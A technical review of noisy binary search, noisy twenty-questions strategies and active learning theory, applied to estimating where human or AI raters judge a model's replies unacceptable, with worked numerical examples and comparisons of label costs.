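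When the response is smooth, no method can make the error shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of answers. For a logistic curve of known steepness, the standard error in this example is at least 200/√T places by the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates. That is at least 10 places after 400 answers and at least one place after 40,000.

These results are about long searches. On small budgets, *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* found that power-one tests performed poorly. Its alternative, estimating p from repeated answers as described in the previous section, is biased near the threshold. If a rater guesses ten times, an average of 6.2 answers fall on the majority side, so the estimate of p averages about 0.38 when the true value is 0.5. The update then treats noise as evidence. Asking at a random quantile of the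 posterior, instead of always at the median, was crucial for keeping such errors from building up.

### Accepting any position within a tolerance

If raters split almost evenly over both reply 300 and reply 301, it may not matter which is the first unacceptable one. Karp and Kleinberg turned this idea into a search problem in 2007. Given n coins arranged in order of their unknown chances of landing heads, the task is to find any place in the order where this chance is within ε of a target τ. For raters, "heads" is the verdict "unacceptable". With τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, any reply that 40% to 60% of raters would reject is a correct result.

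Gretta and Price report that Karp and Kleinberg showed the number of questions needed grows in proportion to log n/ε², where n is the length of the list. The growth stays logarithmic even though the answers to some questions may be no more reliable than coin flips, because the searcher never has to settle those questions.

For the logistic rater, a tolerance of 0.1 allows any result within 40 places of the threshold. The leading term of Gretta and Price's bound is then about 344 answers for 1,024 replies and about 690 for a million. A tolerance of 0.01 narrows the range to four places, but raises the leading term for 1,024 replies to about 34,700. The number of answers still grows with an inverse square, but it is now the inverse square of a tolerance that the buyer chooses, so the buyer can decide when more precision stops being worth the money.

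The target τ can be something other than an even split, such as the point where 90% of raters accept a reply. When the tolerance ε is small, the number of answers needed is proportional to τ(1 − τ), so finding the 90% point takes only about 36% as many answers as finding an even split with the same ε.

Constant factors also matter. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms beats ordinary binary search with repetition only on lists of more than about 10^(10^11) items. The algorithm is inefficient partly because its updates are conservative, changing the weights by less than a third as much as Bayes' rule would.

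Gretta and Price use the full Bayesian update, as though every answer had error probability ½ − ε. This alone isn't reliable, because no single position accumulates enough weight if many questions near the threshold are slightly harder than assumed. But they prove that, with high probability, a certain share of the search's questions fall at acceptable positions, so it is enough to sort the positions it asked about, pick a few at regular intervals and run a second, cruder search among those. In their experiments with ε = 0.1, this method beat repetition on lists of 1,000 or more and needed 2.3 times fewer answers on a list of a billion.

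### Responses that jump at the threshold

Sometimes the error probability does not approach one half near the threshold. Suppose the replies are ordered by the drug dose they recommend, and the rater checks each dose against a legal maximum. The rater's errors would then be misreadings, about as likely just above the limit as far above it. Frazier and colleagues prove that in such cases their method converges exponentially in the total number of answers.

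Sequential Probability Ratio Bisection, the method of Yu and colleagues, adapts to smooth and jumping responses without advance knowledge of which applies. It uses numerical responses, such as ratings above or below zero, and works as follows:

1. Ask at one point until the running total of the responses crosses a growing boundary. The sign shows which side of the threshold the point is on, and the average estimates the size of the response there.
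2. Keep an interval with a negative response at one end and a positive response at the other. While it is wide, ask next in the middle.
3. Once it is narrow, draw a straight line between the estimated responses at its two ends and ask next where the line crosses zero.
4. After each stage, ask again at the end that has not moved. If its sign has changed, go back to an earlier interval.

The straight line helps when responses are smooth, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short interval. The point where the line crosses zero is therefore usually much closer to the threshold than the midpoint is. Yu and colleagues calculate that k halvings alone would take about k²4^k answers, which is slightly worse than the square-root rate. With the line, the method achieves the T^(−1/2) rate with the smallest possible variance.

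They describe the convergence as exponential when the response jumps, but the bound they prove is closer to exp(−√T), with logarithmic factors in the exponent, because they halve the permitted chance of a wrong verdict at every stage. Stage k then takes about k times as many answers as the first, so k stages take about k² answers, and an error of 2^(−k) after k stages is an error of about 2^(−√T) after T answers. Frazier and colleagues permit the same chance of a wrong verdict in every test, which is why their rate is exponential in T itself. The benefit of the stricter tests is a series of intervals that all contain the threshold with a stated probability. Stochastic approximation achieves a rate of only 1/T when the response jumps.

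In the opposite case, the response curve is flat at the threshold, as might happen if a long stretch of the list held replies of nearly equal quality. For a cubic-shaped curve, Yu and colleagues obtain a rate close to T^(−1/6), so halving the error takes about 64 times as many answers.

### Thresholds in perception and careless errors

Psychophysicists, who study how perception depends on physical stimuli, have long run searches like these on people. *Sit still and pay attention*, a study of children's concentration during such tests, defines the threshold as the smallest stimulus to which an observer responds accurately. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022) describes a non-adaptive approach, the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter chooses a wide range of stimuli in advance. This reveals the whole response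 curve.

In a staircase, the simplest adaptive procedure, the experimenter makes the stimulus weaker after a run of correct answers and stronger after a mistake. If the stimulus gets weaker after three correct answers in a row and stronger after one mistake, the staircase settles where the observer has an even chance of giving three correct answers in a row. At that level the observer is right 79% of the time, since 0.79³ is about one half.

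QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, is close to probabilistic bisection but multiplies the posterior by a smooth response curve instead of two constants. A surprising answer to an easy question therefore counts for a lot, and one to a hard question for very little. *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method* gives the curve for a test of smell. If a stimulus lies u units above the threshold on the scale of concentration, the chance of a correct answer is

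λc + (1 − λ)[1 − (1 − c) exp(−10^(βu))].

Here β = 3.5 sets the steepness, c = 1/3 is the chance of guessing right, and λ = 0.01 is the lapse rate, the share of trials on which the observer is not paying attention and guesses. The formula gives 34% correct at 0.5 units below the threshold, 75% at the threshold and 99% at 0.3 units above it.

On a logistic curve, a questioner who knows the curve learns most about the threshold's position from replies that a rater judges correctly only half the time, because the share of "unacceptable" verdicts changes fastest there. The Cramér–Rao figures above depend on this. The same questions look useless in ordinary bisection, since one answer gives almost no information about which side of the threshold the reply is on. When observers can be right by guessing, somewhat easier questions are better. The smell test and the hearing tests in *Validation of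 the adaptive scan method in the quest for time-efficient methods* aimed at 80% correct, while QUEST settled near 75% in *Walking modulates visual detection performance according to stride cycle phase*.

The drawback is that the result depends on the assumed curve. QUEST assumes a fixed steepness. Kontsevich and Tyler's psi method estimates the steepness and the threshold together, and Watson's QUEST+ can also estimate other unknowns, including the lapse rate.

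Leaving lapses out of the model can badly distort the threshold estimate. Suppose the logistic rater misclassifies a reply 700 places from the threshold through inattention. Without a lapse rate, the curve gives such an error a probability of 0.0009, and one careless answer shifts the odds against the true position by a factor of about 1,100. If the curve allows the rater to guess on 2% of questions, the error probability never falls below 1%, and no single answer can shift the odds by more than a factor of 99. The right allowance for lapses varies. The smell and walking studies both set λ to 0.01, while the hearing study set it to 0.077. *Sit still and pay attention* attributes lapses partly to the tests, which are often long and repetitive, as comparing AI outputs all day can also be. The choice of procedure can also affect threshold estimates, which differed between procedures in *Psychophysics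 with children* but were comparable in an earlier study.

Some work on RLHF already includes a lapse rate under another name. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe labelling as a Bradley–Terry choice that is then reversed with probability f. If f is the same for every pair, a Bradley–Terry error probability of e becomes f + (1 − 2f)e, which is a response curve with a lapse rate of 2f. Xu and colleagues reject a constant f because the chance of a slip should depend on what the rater is reading. They estimate f for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the reward margin. Experimenters can't set this margin as they would set the strength of a stimulus in psychophysics, so it has to be estimated, here by the language model under training. If that model misjudges which replies are close, it will also misjudge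 which labels to trust.

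## Choosing the most informative question in noisy twenty questions

The searches so far ask only whether the target lies before or after some point on a list, whereas noisy twenty questions allows questions about any set of possibilities. Suppose an AI system's eight-step solution to an engineering problem contains exactly one mistake, and a rater with p = 0.25 answers questions about where it is. The questioner could ask whether the mistake is in the first four steps, in an odd-numbered step, or in a step that uses a conversion table. *Searching with Measurement Dependent Noise* (Kaspi, Shayevitz and Javidi, 2016) traces the game to Rényi, whose oracle gives wrong answers at random, and to Ulam, whose oracle is an adversary who can lie only a limited number of times.

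### What a question is worth

If the posterior gives a set probability u, the rater says "yes" with probability u(1 − p) + (1 − u)p. The expected information from the answer is

H(u(1 − p) + (1 − u)p) − H(p).

The first term is the uncertainty about the rater's answer, and the second is the part of that uncertainty due to the rater's unreliability. The formula depends on the set only through u. The information is greatest at u = ½, where it equals the capacity, I(p).

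Always asking the most informative next question is optimal here, by the theorem of Jedynak and colleagues mentioned earlier. In other problems this is often poor planning, because a less informative question now might make a much better one possible later. The proof works backwards from the last question. The best final question reduces entropy by I(p) on average, whatever the posterior. With two questions left, the answer to the first therefore can't change how much the second can achieve, so the first should be as informative as possible. The same argument extends to any number of questions. After m questions chosen this way, the expected entropy has fallen by m × I(p), and no strategy does better. The proof assumes a continuous target, for which some set always has a probability of exactly one half. A list may have no such set.

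*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) has a similar result for questions that ask people which option they prefer. The information a question provides depends only on the predicted probabilities of the answers and on the noise, so every question can remove the same amount of entropy if the questioner is free to invent suitable options.

An even split is best when both kinds of error are equally likely. Suppose the rater never says "yes" wrongly but says "no" half the time when the mistake is in the set. By Jedynak and colleagues' formula for this case, the best set has a 40% probability of containing the mistake. Asking about that set yields 0.322 bits, compared with 0.311 for an even split, a difference of only about 0.01 bits.

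### Choosing among equally informative questions

If all eight steps are equally suspect, the entropy is 3 bits and any set of four steps has probability one half. There are 70 such sets but only 35 different questions, since asking about a set is the same as asking about the other four steps. Each question yields 0.189 bits. If the questioner asks about steps 1 to 4 and the rater says "yes", each of those steps then has a probability of 18.75% and each of the others 6.25%, and the entropy falls to 2.81 bits. The sets with probability one half are now those with two steps from each group, such as steps 1, 2, 5 and 6, which leaves 18 equally good questions.

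The questioner can therefore choose the one that people find easiest to answer. The theory treats all 18 as equally hard, but a rater may well make more mistakes when asked about steps 2, 3, 5 and 8 than when asked about steps 1, 2, 5 and 6. A slightly unbalanced question may be better still if it is easier to answer. The correct answer to "Is the mistake in step 1 or 2?" is yes with probability 37.5%, and the question yields 0.177 bits, only 6% less than the best questions. If its simplicity lowers the rater's error probability from 25% to 20%, it yields 0.262 bits, 39% more than a balanced question at the old error rate.

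When answers are always correct, restricting the game to simple questions adds very little to the number needed. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) shows that asking only "Does it come before this item?" and "Is it this item?" is enough to find the target with, on average, at most one question more than the entropy. The second kind is necessary for this bound because, if an item in the middle of the list is almost certainly the target, confirming it takes two comparisons but only one direct question.

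### Questions fixed in advance

Jedynak and colleagues also found a series of questions that is just as good by the entropy measure but doesn't depend on the answers. In the medical example, the 1,024 replies are numbered from 0 to 1,023, and each number is written as ten binary digits. The first question asks whether the first digit of the target's number is 1, which is true if the target is in the upper half of the list. The second asks whether the second digit is 1, which is true if the target is in the second or fourth quarter. If every position is equally likely at the start, each digit has an even chance of being 1 whatever the rater has said about the others, so every question is optimal and the questioner can write out all ten beforehand. Entropy falls by exactly I(p) with each answer, whereas in probabilistic bisection the drop averages I(p) but varies a lot from run to run.

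The estimate can still be very poor. With p = 0.25, the answer about the first binary digit is wrong a quarter of the time, and no later question would reveal the error. Entropy measures how many possibilities remain plausible and ignores how far apart they are. Two equally likely replies leave one bit of uncertainty whether they are 300 and 301 or 300 and 812, which differ only in the first digit. Chung, Sadler and colleagues (2016), in *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem*, point out that the estimation error never converges to zero, however many digits the questioner asks about. On a continuous scale with p = 0.25, the root-mean-square error of the best estimate is 29% of the scale's length before the first question and 25% after infinitely many.

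When a near miss is useful, the questioner therefore needs another way to choose among questions that reduce entropy equally. Chung and colleagues prove that asking at the median gives the largest expected reduction in variance from the next answer. As the first question, it reduces variance four times as much as asking about the second binary digit. They add that this result does not make asking at the median the best policy over a whole series of questions.

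A similar problem arises with two unknowns. A project looking for one threshold for caution and another for tone can lower the total entropy without limit by asking only about caution, while learning nothing about tone. Jedynak and colleagues solve this by choosing the topic of each question at random, in proportion to the capacity of questions about the *other* topic. With p = 0.1 for caution and 0.25 for tone, 74% of the questions would be about tone, where the answers carry less information.

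Reducing entropy is a more sensible goal when a near miss is worth no more than a distant one, as in the search for the faulty step. Jedynak and colleagues tested their fixed questions on noisy images of 65,536 pixels, each with a letter T somewhere in it. They used the answers to sixteen crude questions, one for each binary digit of the row and column, to rank the pixels, then checked them in that order with an exact test. The search needed a median of 647 checks and a mean of about 2,020, which they describe as 15 times faster than an exhaustive search. A project could similarly use cheap AI judgments to rank the candidates and have humans check them carefully in that order.

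Fixed questions can also give accurate estimates if they include redundancy. The simplest way is to repeat questions about the early digits more often than questions about the later ones. To get k digits right, the number of repeats has to grow steadily from the last digit to the first, so the total number of questions grows as k². The squared error then shrinks exponentially only in the square root of the number of questions. Chung and colleagues instead use an error-correcting code that protects the early digits more, and the squared error shrinks exponentially in the number of questions itself, as with adaptive bisection.

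Kaspi and colleagues describe a more general code. The questioner gives every position a random string of yes-or-no entries, then asks whether the target is among the positions whose first entry is "yes", then among those whose second entry is "yes", and so on. At the end, the questioner picks the position whose string best matches the answers. If p is constant, this takes about log₂(n)/I(p) questions on a very long list, the same leading term as for the best adaptive search. The leading terms match because feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, as Shannon proved. On lists of ordinary length, though, adaptive searches need fewer questions for the same reliability.

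### Labelling in large batches

These results seem useful to projects that send out thousands of questions at once only if raters can answer the fixed questions, which ask about scattered sets. Raters who judge replies one at a time can't answer them, because a verdict on reply 512, for example, shows only whether the threshold comes before or after that point. To say whether the threshold lies in either the second or the fourth quarter of the list, a rater would already have to know roughly where it is.

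With single verdicts, choosing every question in advance takes far more questions than adapting to the answers. Even if every answer is correct, finding the threshold among 1,024 replies in one batch takes 1,023 verdicts, because the answer could change between any two neighbours. If each batch is chosen using earlier results, the total falls to 62 verdicts with two batches, 28 with three and 15 with five. A fully adaptive search takes ten, so most of the reduction comes from adapting once or twice.

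Small batches lose even less information when raters are unreliable. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero, 2013) compares asking several respondents in turn with asking them all at once. It proves that both remove the same entropy on average, the sum of the respondents' capacities, if questions can be about any set and the errors are independent. The simultaneous questions have to overlap. With two respondents and a uniform posterior, one could ask the first about replies 129 to 640 and the second about replies 385 to 896. The target is then equally likely to be in both ranges, only the first, only the second, or neither.

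Two single verdicts can't achieve this, since two cuts divide a list into only three parts, but the loss is small. For two raters with p = 0.25, the best pair of cuts leaves about 42% of the probability in each outer part and yields 0.345 bits, compared with 0.377 bits for asking the raters in turn.

### A person and a machine answering together

Tsiligkaridis and colleagues apply their theory to a person and a machine that jointly search for a target. In their example, the target is a toxin that shows up as a peak in a chemical spectrum. A robot can measure a peak's position very precisely but has trouble telling real peaks from false ones, which a human expert does more easily.

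In the model, the machine's error probability is constant, while the person's is

½ − min(c, μd^(κ−1)),

where d is the distance between the target and the current estimate. The constant c limits how accurate the person can be, and μ and κ determine how quickly accuracy fades as the questions become finer. With κ = 2, the person's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the distance, as it does for the logistic rater near the threshold. With κ close to 1, it hardly shrinks at all until the distance is tiny.

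The person therefore helps most at the beginning. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues measure this with a "human gain ratio", which divides a bound on the squared error of the machine alone by the corresponding bound for the machine and person together. The ratio rises over the first questions, then falls towards one. Under this model, a project should give people the coarse questions and machines the fine ones, rather than sending the closest cases to people.

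The evidence for the model is thin because no people took part. In one simulation, the machine had an error probability of 0.4, and the person had c = 0.4, μ = 0.45 and κ = 1.1. The person and the machine together did better than two machines over a wide range of search lengths, but these settings almost guarantee that result. According to the formula, the person errs 11% of the time when the estimate is a quarter of the range from the target, and 28% of the time when it is one simulation cell (1/1,500 of the range) away. Both rates are well below the machine's 40%. With κ = 2, the same person would be less accurate than the machine whenever the estimate was within 22% of the range from the target.

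Tsiligkaridis and colleagues also account for the price of each answer. If the number of questions is fixed and only one respondent can answer each, the best choice maximizes capacity minus γ times the price, where γ is the number of bits a unit of money should buy. Suppose a person with p = 0.1 charges $1 per answer and an AI judge with p = 0.3 costs one cent. The rule selects the person if an additional bit is worth more than about $2.40. A buyer who can ask any number of questions should instead compare bits per dollar, which are 0.53 for the person and about 12 for the AI judge. That comparison assumes the AI judge's errors are independent from one answer to the next, and the sum of capacities assumes the person and the AI judge do not make the same mistakes. If confident wording misleads both, two wrong answers will look like strong evidence.

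When the error probabilities are unknown, the questioner has to learn them along with the target. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues show that the median is then no longer the best place to ask, and that the most informative respondent can change during the search.

### When the noise depends on the question

A reviewer asked whether 500 lines of code contain any mistake will probably miss more than a reviewer asked about 30 lines. Kaspi and colleagues study this kind of noise, in which the error probability grows with the size of the set being asked about. In one of their examples, a search for a lifeboat in satellite images, pictures of larger areas contain more waves and debris that look like a boat.

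Under such noise, questions with equal posterior probabilities are no longer equally informative. *Privacy-Resolution Tradeoff for Adaptive Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) uses p = 0.1 + 0.3q as a numerical example, where q is the share of the whole range that the set covers. Suppose a program has 1,024 lines and earlier answers have narrowed a bug down to lines 300 to 363, all equally likely. For both "Is it before line 332?" and "Is it in lines 332 to 363?", the true answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The first question covers 331 lines, so p is 0.20 and the answer provides 0.28 bits of information. The second covers 32 lines, so p is 0.11 and the answer provides 0.50 bits.

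Adaptive questioning now has a much larger advantage. Someone who fixes all the questions in advance doesn't know where to look closely, so every question must cover a substantial part of the range. By Kaspi and colleagues' formula, the best fixed questions in this example cover about 28% of it and yield 0.255 bits each. An adaptive search can ask about smaller and smaller sets, for which the error probability approaches 0.1, so in the long run it yields 0.53 bits per question, about twice as much. With other noise functions the ratio can be arbitrarily large. Three batches of questions are enough to reach the adaptive rate on very long searches, if each batch depends on the answers to the one before. In *Low Complexity Sequential Search with Size-Dependent Measurement Noise*, Chiu and Javidi (2020) found that the three-batch method did rather poorly on shorter searches. One of their own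 methods asks only about unbroken intervals, which are easier to describe to a person than scattered sets, and still achieves the optimal rate in the long run.

Chiu and Javidi also report that bisection at the median does relatively poorly when noise depends on the size of the set, but is close to optimal when the noise depends on the distance from the target. Choosing good questions therefore requires knowing which kind of noise a task has. Questions get easier as a search for a bug narrows, because there is less to read, but they get harder as a search for a threshold of acceptability narrows, as they did for the logistic rater.

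Sun and Zhou cite *Twenty questions with random error*, a 2025 monograph by Zhou and Hero, as a summary of the field. They name two main results on the advantage of adaptive questioning, a proof by Kaspi and colleagues in the limit and a later proof by Zhou and Hero for finite numbers of questions. Their own paper studies a disadvantage, that adaptive questions reveal what the questioner has learned. If the target is 3 on a scale from 1 to 16, bisection asks whether it is greater than 8, 4, 2 and 3, and an eavesdropper who hears only the questions knows that it is 3 or 4. Raters also hear the questions, and if they notice that the search has narrowed to close calls and therefore judge differently, their errors depend on how the algorithm selects questions, which violates the fourth premise.

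Little of this theory was developed for human raters. *Adaptive Beam Alignment using Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation with Trained Questioner* (2026) applies it to aiming radio beams. *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (Zhou and Hero, 2020) does give people as an example of noise that depends on the question, because their personal biases about the target may affect their answers. But its theorems let the noise depend only on the size of the set being asked about. They do not cover a rater who is biased towards one part of the range, who would answer questions about two sets of equal size with different accuracy.

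## Learning a decision rule from noisy labels

In an ordered list, the only unknown is a position. Real replies differ in many ways, such as whether they recommend a dose, mention side effects or sound casual, and nobody knows beforehand how these features combine to make a reply unacceptable. The task is then to learn a decision rule that takes a reply's features and returns "accept" or "reject".

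An active learning algorithm usually chooses which replies to have labelled from a large unlabelled pool, while passive learning uses labels for replies drawn at random. Theorists compare the two by their label complexity, the number of labels needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. Learning a threshold is the standard example of active learning needing far fewer labels. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), if there is no noise, finding a threshold with an error of at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. The earlier example shows the same gap, with 1,023 verdicts in a single batch and ten in an adaptive search.

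### Splitting the remaining rules

Generalised binary search, Nowak's method of asking about the example on which the surviving rules split most evenly, discards every rule that an answer contradicts. Suppose reply A recommends a dose, B leaves out side effects, C is casual, D recommends a dose and is casual, and E leaves out side effects and is casual. Six candidate rules give these verdicts:

| Reject a reply if it… | A | B | C | D | E |
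|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. recommends a dose | reject | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| 2. leaves out side effects | accept | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| 3. is casual | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. recommends a dose and leaves out side effects | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 5. recommends a dose or leaves out side effects | reject | reject | accept | reject | reject |
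| 6. recommends a dose or is casual | reject | accept | reject | reject | reject |

Reply A splits the rules three to three, so the search starts there. If rule 5 is correct and the rater rejects A, rules 1, 5 and 6 remain. If the rater then rejects B, only rule 5 remains after two labels.

If the rater wrongly accepts A, the search permanently discards rule 5. Rules 2, 3 and 4 remain, and when the rater correctly rejects B, the search ends with rule 2. That rule accepts any reply that recommends a dose and lists side effects, however dangerous the dose. As in ordinary binary search, the answers give no sign of the mistake.

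Nowak's noisy version reweights the rules after each label, as probabilistic bisection does with positions. It multiplies the weights of the rules that agree by 1 − a and the others by a, where a is again the assumed error probability, and next asks about the reply that splits the total weight most evenly. With a = 0.25 and the same wrong first label, the weights develop as follows, in per cent:

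| Rule | Start | A: accept (wrong) | D: reject | C: accept | A: reject | B: reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 25 | 13 | 19 | 10 | 17 |
| 3 | 17 | 25 | 38 | 19 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 17 | 25 | 13 | 19 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 19 | 30 | 50 |
| 6 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

After five labels, the correct rule has three times the weight of any other rule. This recovery depends on asking about reply A again in the fourth question. A rater who remembers the first verdict and repeats it would lower rule 5's weight further.

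### When the cost is logarithmic

Repeated halving works only if some reply always splits the remaining rules reasonably well. Nowak gives two conditions that ensure this.

One is about balance. Each reply gets a share of a total of one, and the shares are chosen so that every rule rejects as close to half of the total as possible. The coherence parameter c* is the difference between the accepted and rejected shares for the least balanced rule. It is 0 if every rule rejects exactly half, and 1 if some rule gives the same verdict on everything. In the table, rule 4 accepts all five replies, so c* = 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Adding a reply F that recommends a dose and leaves out side effects fixes this. If B, C and F each get a third of the total, every rule rejects either one third or two thirds, so c* = 1/3.

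The other condition is that a chain of replies must connect any two replies, with at most k rules changing their verdict at each step. If most rules accept one reply and most reject another, the majority verdict must change somewhere along the chain between them. Since at most k rules change at each step, a reply near that point splits the rules almost evenly, unless few rules are left.

With N candidate rules and no noise, the search then needs at most log N / log(1/λ) labels, rounded up, where λ is the larger of (1 + c*)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2). Nowak shows that c* = 0 and k = 1 for linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. For 1,024 such rules, the bound is 18 labels, compared with ten for binary search on a list of 1,024 positions.

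With noise, a slightly randomised version of the reweighting method also needs a number of labels proportional to log N if k = 1. Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* calls it the first algorithm for the problem that is optimal up to a constant factor. Majority voting again needs more labels. For p = 0.25, 1,024 linear rules and a 1% chance of failure, the best setting of a is about 0.37, which gives a bound of about 340 labels. The proof needs the assumed error probability a to be above the true probability p, because the bound gives no convergence at a = p.

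The result for linear rules assumes that the algorithm can ask about any combination of feature values. A finite pool may not contain a reply with the combination it needs, and a person may not be able to sensibly judge a reply written to fit. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) cite 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum as a warning that too rich a set of questions can work badly in practice.

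### Rules that are expensive to find without noise

Suppose the unacceptable replies form a band of ten somewhere in the list of 1,024, with acceptable replies on both sides. An "acceptable" label rules out only that position. Any algorithm may need about 100 labels to hit the band, which is about as many as choosing replies at random would take. If someone first supplies one unacceptable reply, two binary searches find the ends of the band in about 18 labels.

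Dasgupta used this kind of example in 2005 to show that active choice can gain essentially nothing even when every label is correct. Hanneke and Yang (2014) recount in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that thresholds and bands take about the same number of random labels to learn, but that choosing the labels greatly reduces the number only for thresholds. In the worst case, most classes of practical interest resemble bands, including linear rules with two features. If the replies lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the algorithm may have to check them all. The worst case is not always relevant, though. A band covering 30% of the list turns up after about three random labels. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta therefore measures difficulty with a parameter that depends on the target rule, the distribution of the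 data and the desired accuracy.

The disagreement coefficient is a widely used measure of this kind. To calculate it, we take all the rules that differ from the best rule on at most a share r of replies, find the share of replies on which at least one of them differs from the best rule, and divide that share by r. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all r down to the accuracy of interest.

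The disagreement coefficient is 2 for thresholds, because the rules within r of the best one differ from it only in a strip extending r to either side of its threshold. For bands it can be as large as 1/ε. If the best rule accepts everything, then for each reply there is a nearby rule that rejects only a tiny band containing it, so every reply on the list is one that some nearby rule would reject.

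The coefficient matters because many algorithms request a label only when the surviving rules disagree about a reply. If it is small, the region of disagreement shrinks along with the error, and each halving of the error takes about the same number of labels. If it is 1/ε, the region doesn't shrink and the algorithm keeps requesting labels for everything. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives a value of order √d for linear rules with d features if the data are spread evenly over a sphere, so with 100 features it would be about ten. Hanneke and Yang prove that its worst value over all data distributions is the smaller of 1/ε and the star number. The star number is the size of the largest set of examples where, for each example, another rule differs from a single base rule on that example and no other in the set. It is 2 for thresholds and infinite for bands and for linear rules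 with two or more features. A large saving on linear rules with correct labels therefore depends on how the replies are distributed, and a project would have to check this for its own pool.

### Three noise conditions

Bounded noise, also called Massart noise, is the mildest condition. The correct rule is among the candidates, and each reply is wrong with probability at most p, where p is a constant below one half.

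Under Tsybakov noise, the error probability can approach one half, as it did for the logistic rater near the threshold, but only for a limited share of replies. The share whose error probability is within γ of one half is at most a constant times γ^(1/(κ − 1)), where κ is greater than 1. With κ = 2, halving γ halves this limit. Larger values of κ allow more replies with error probabilities near one half, and as κ approaches 1 the condition approaches bounded noise. The correct rule must still be among the candidates.

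Agnostic noise drops that requirement too. The best candidate rule disagrees with the labels on a share ν of replies, and the disagreement can have any cause. For example, raters may make mistakes, or they may dislike sarcasm when no candidate rule accounts for it. Here ε is the excess error, which is the learned rule's rate of disagreement with the labels minus the best candidate's.

The following table, based on Hanneke and Yang's comparison, shows how the number of labels grows in the worst case. It leaves out constants, the effect of the number of features, and logarithmic factors, except log(1/ε), which it includes where there is no larger term.

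| Noise | Random labels | Chosen labels, thresholds | Chosen labels, bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | 1/ε |
| Bounded by p | 1/((1 − 2p)ε) | log(1/ε)/(1 − 2p)² | 1/((1 − 2p)ε) |
| Tsybakov, κ below 2 | ε^(−(2 − 1/κ)) | ε^(−(2 − 2/κ)) | 1/ε |
| Tsybakov, κ of 2 or more | ε^(−(2 − 1/κ)) | ε^(−(2 − 2/κ)) | ε^(−(2 − 2/κ)) |
| Agnostic | (ν + ε)/ε² | ν²/ε² + log(1/ε) | ν²/ε² + 1/ε |

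Hanneke and Yang were surprised by the row for κ of 2 or more, where active choice helps with every class of rules of finite complexity, including bands. With ε = 0.01 and no noise, learning a band takes about 100 labels, whether random or chosen. With κ = 2, it takes about 1,000 random labels but still only about 100 chosen ones. Their algorithm achieves this because it stops collecting labels for replies that remain undecided after many labels. A power-one test would keep collecting them, but a wrong verdict on these replies hardly matters here because raters are nearly evenly split on them.

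The model also assumes, realistically, that asking for the same label again always returns the same answer. The algorithm therefore asks about several similar replies and takes the majority label. An isolated persistent error then does little harm, but an error that affects all similar replies would still make the majority label wrong.

### Castro and Nowak's rates for thresholds

Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, work out what the margin condition means for a threshold. They let the rater's advantage over guessing grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold raised to the power κ − 1. After n labels, the best achievable excess error then shrinks as n^(−κ/(2κ − 2)) with active choice and as n^(−κ/(2κ − 1)) without it. To reduce the excess error to a tenth, a project has to multiply its labels by:

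| κ | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 |
| 3 | 46 | 22 |
| very large | 100 | 100 |

When κ = 1 (bounded noise), choosing items actively takes a fixed number of extra labels for each tenfold reduction in error, while choosing them at random takes ten times as many labels in total. Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely value in practice, because small errors in measuring the features smooth out any jump in the response. The logistic rater also has κ = 2.

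With κ = 2, the excess error falls as 1/n, while the distance from the threshold falls only as 1/√n, as in the searches above. The error falls faster because a slightly misplaced threshold changes the verdict only on replies where the rater is nearly evenly split. If the learned threshold is 40 places from the logistic rater's, the rule gives the wrong verdict on about 4% of the 1,024 replies, but it disagrees with the rater's labels only about 0.4 percentage points more often than the correct threshold would.

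Excess error falls more slowly when there are more features. For a boundary that is only known to be moderately smooth, Castro and Nowak's general formula with ten features and κ = 2 gives a rate of n^(−2/11) for chosen labels and n^(−1/6) for random ones. Reducing the excess error to a tenth would take about 316,000 times as many labels with active choice and a million times as many without it. Active choice still reduces the number of labels by a factor of about three, but neither increase is feasible. Learning from many features requires stronger assumptions about the rule's shape, such as linearity.

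### When active choice stops paying

The agnostic lower bound of order ν²/ε² comes from the difficulty of telling apart two rules with similar error rates. Suppose raters agree on 80% of replies, and 55% of raters would reject the other 20%, which contain a joke. Two candidate rules match the raters on the first 80%, but one rejects the replies with jokes and the other accepts them. The first rule disagrees with the labels on 9% of all replies and the second on 11%, so choosing the wrong rule raises the error rate by two percentage points.

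To be 99% sure which rule is better, a project needs about 540 labels on replies with jokes. An active algorithm can ask only about those replies, while random labelling needs about 2,700 labels because only a fifth of them are informative. If the raters split 52.5 to 47.5, the rules differ by only one point, and the numbers rise to about 2,160 and 10,800. Halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed with either method, and the active algorithm still needs only a fifth as many. In general, the contested region can be about 2ν wide, so active choice reduces the number of labels by a factor of order 1/ν.

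For ε = 0.01, the leading terms are:

| ν | Random labels | Chosen labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 300 | 4 | 75 times |
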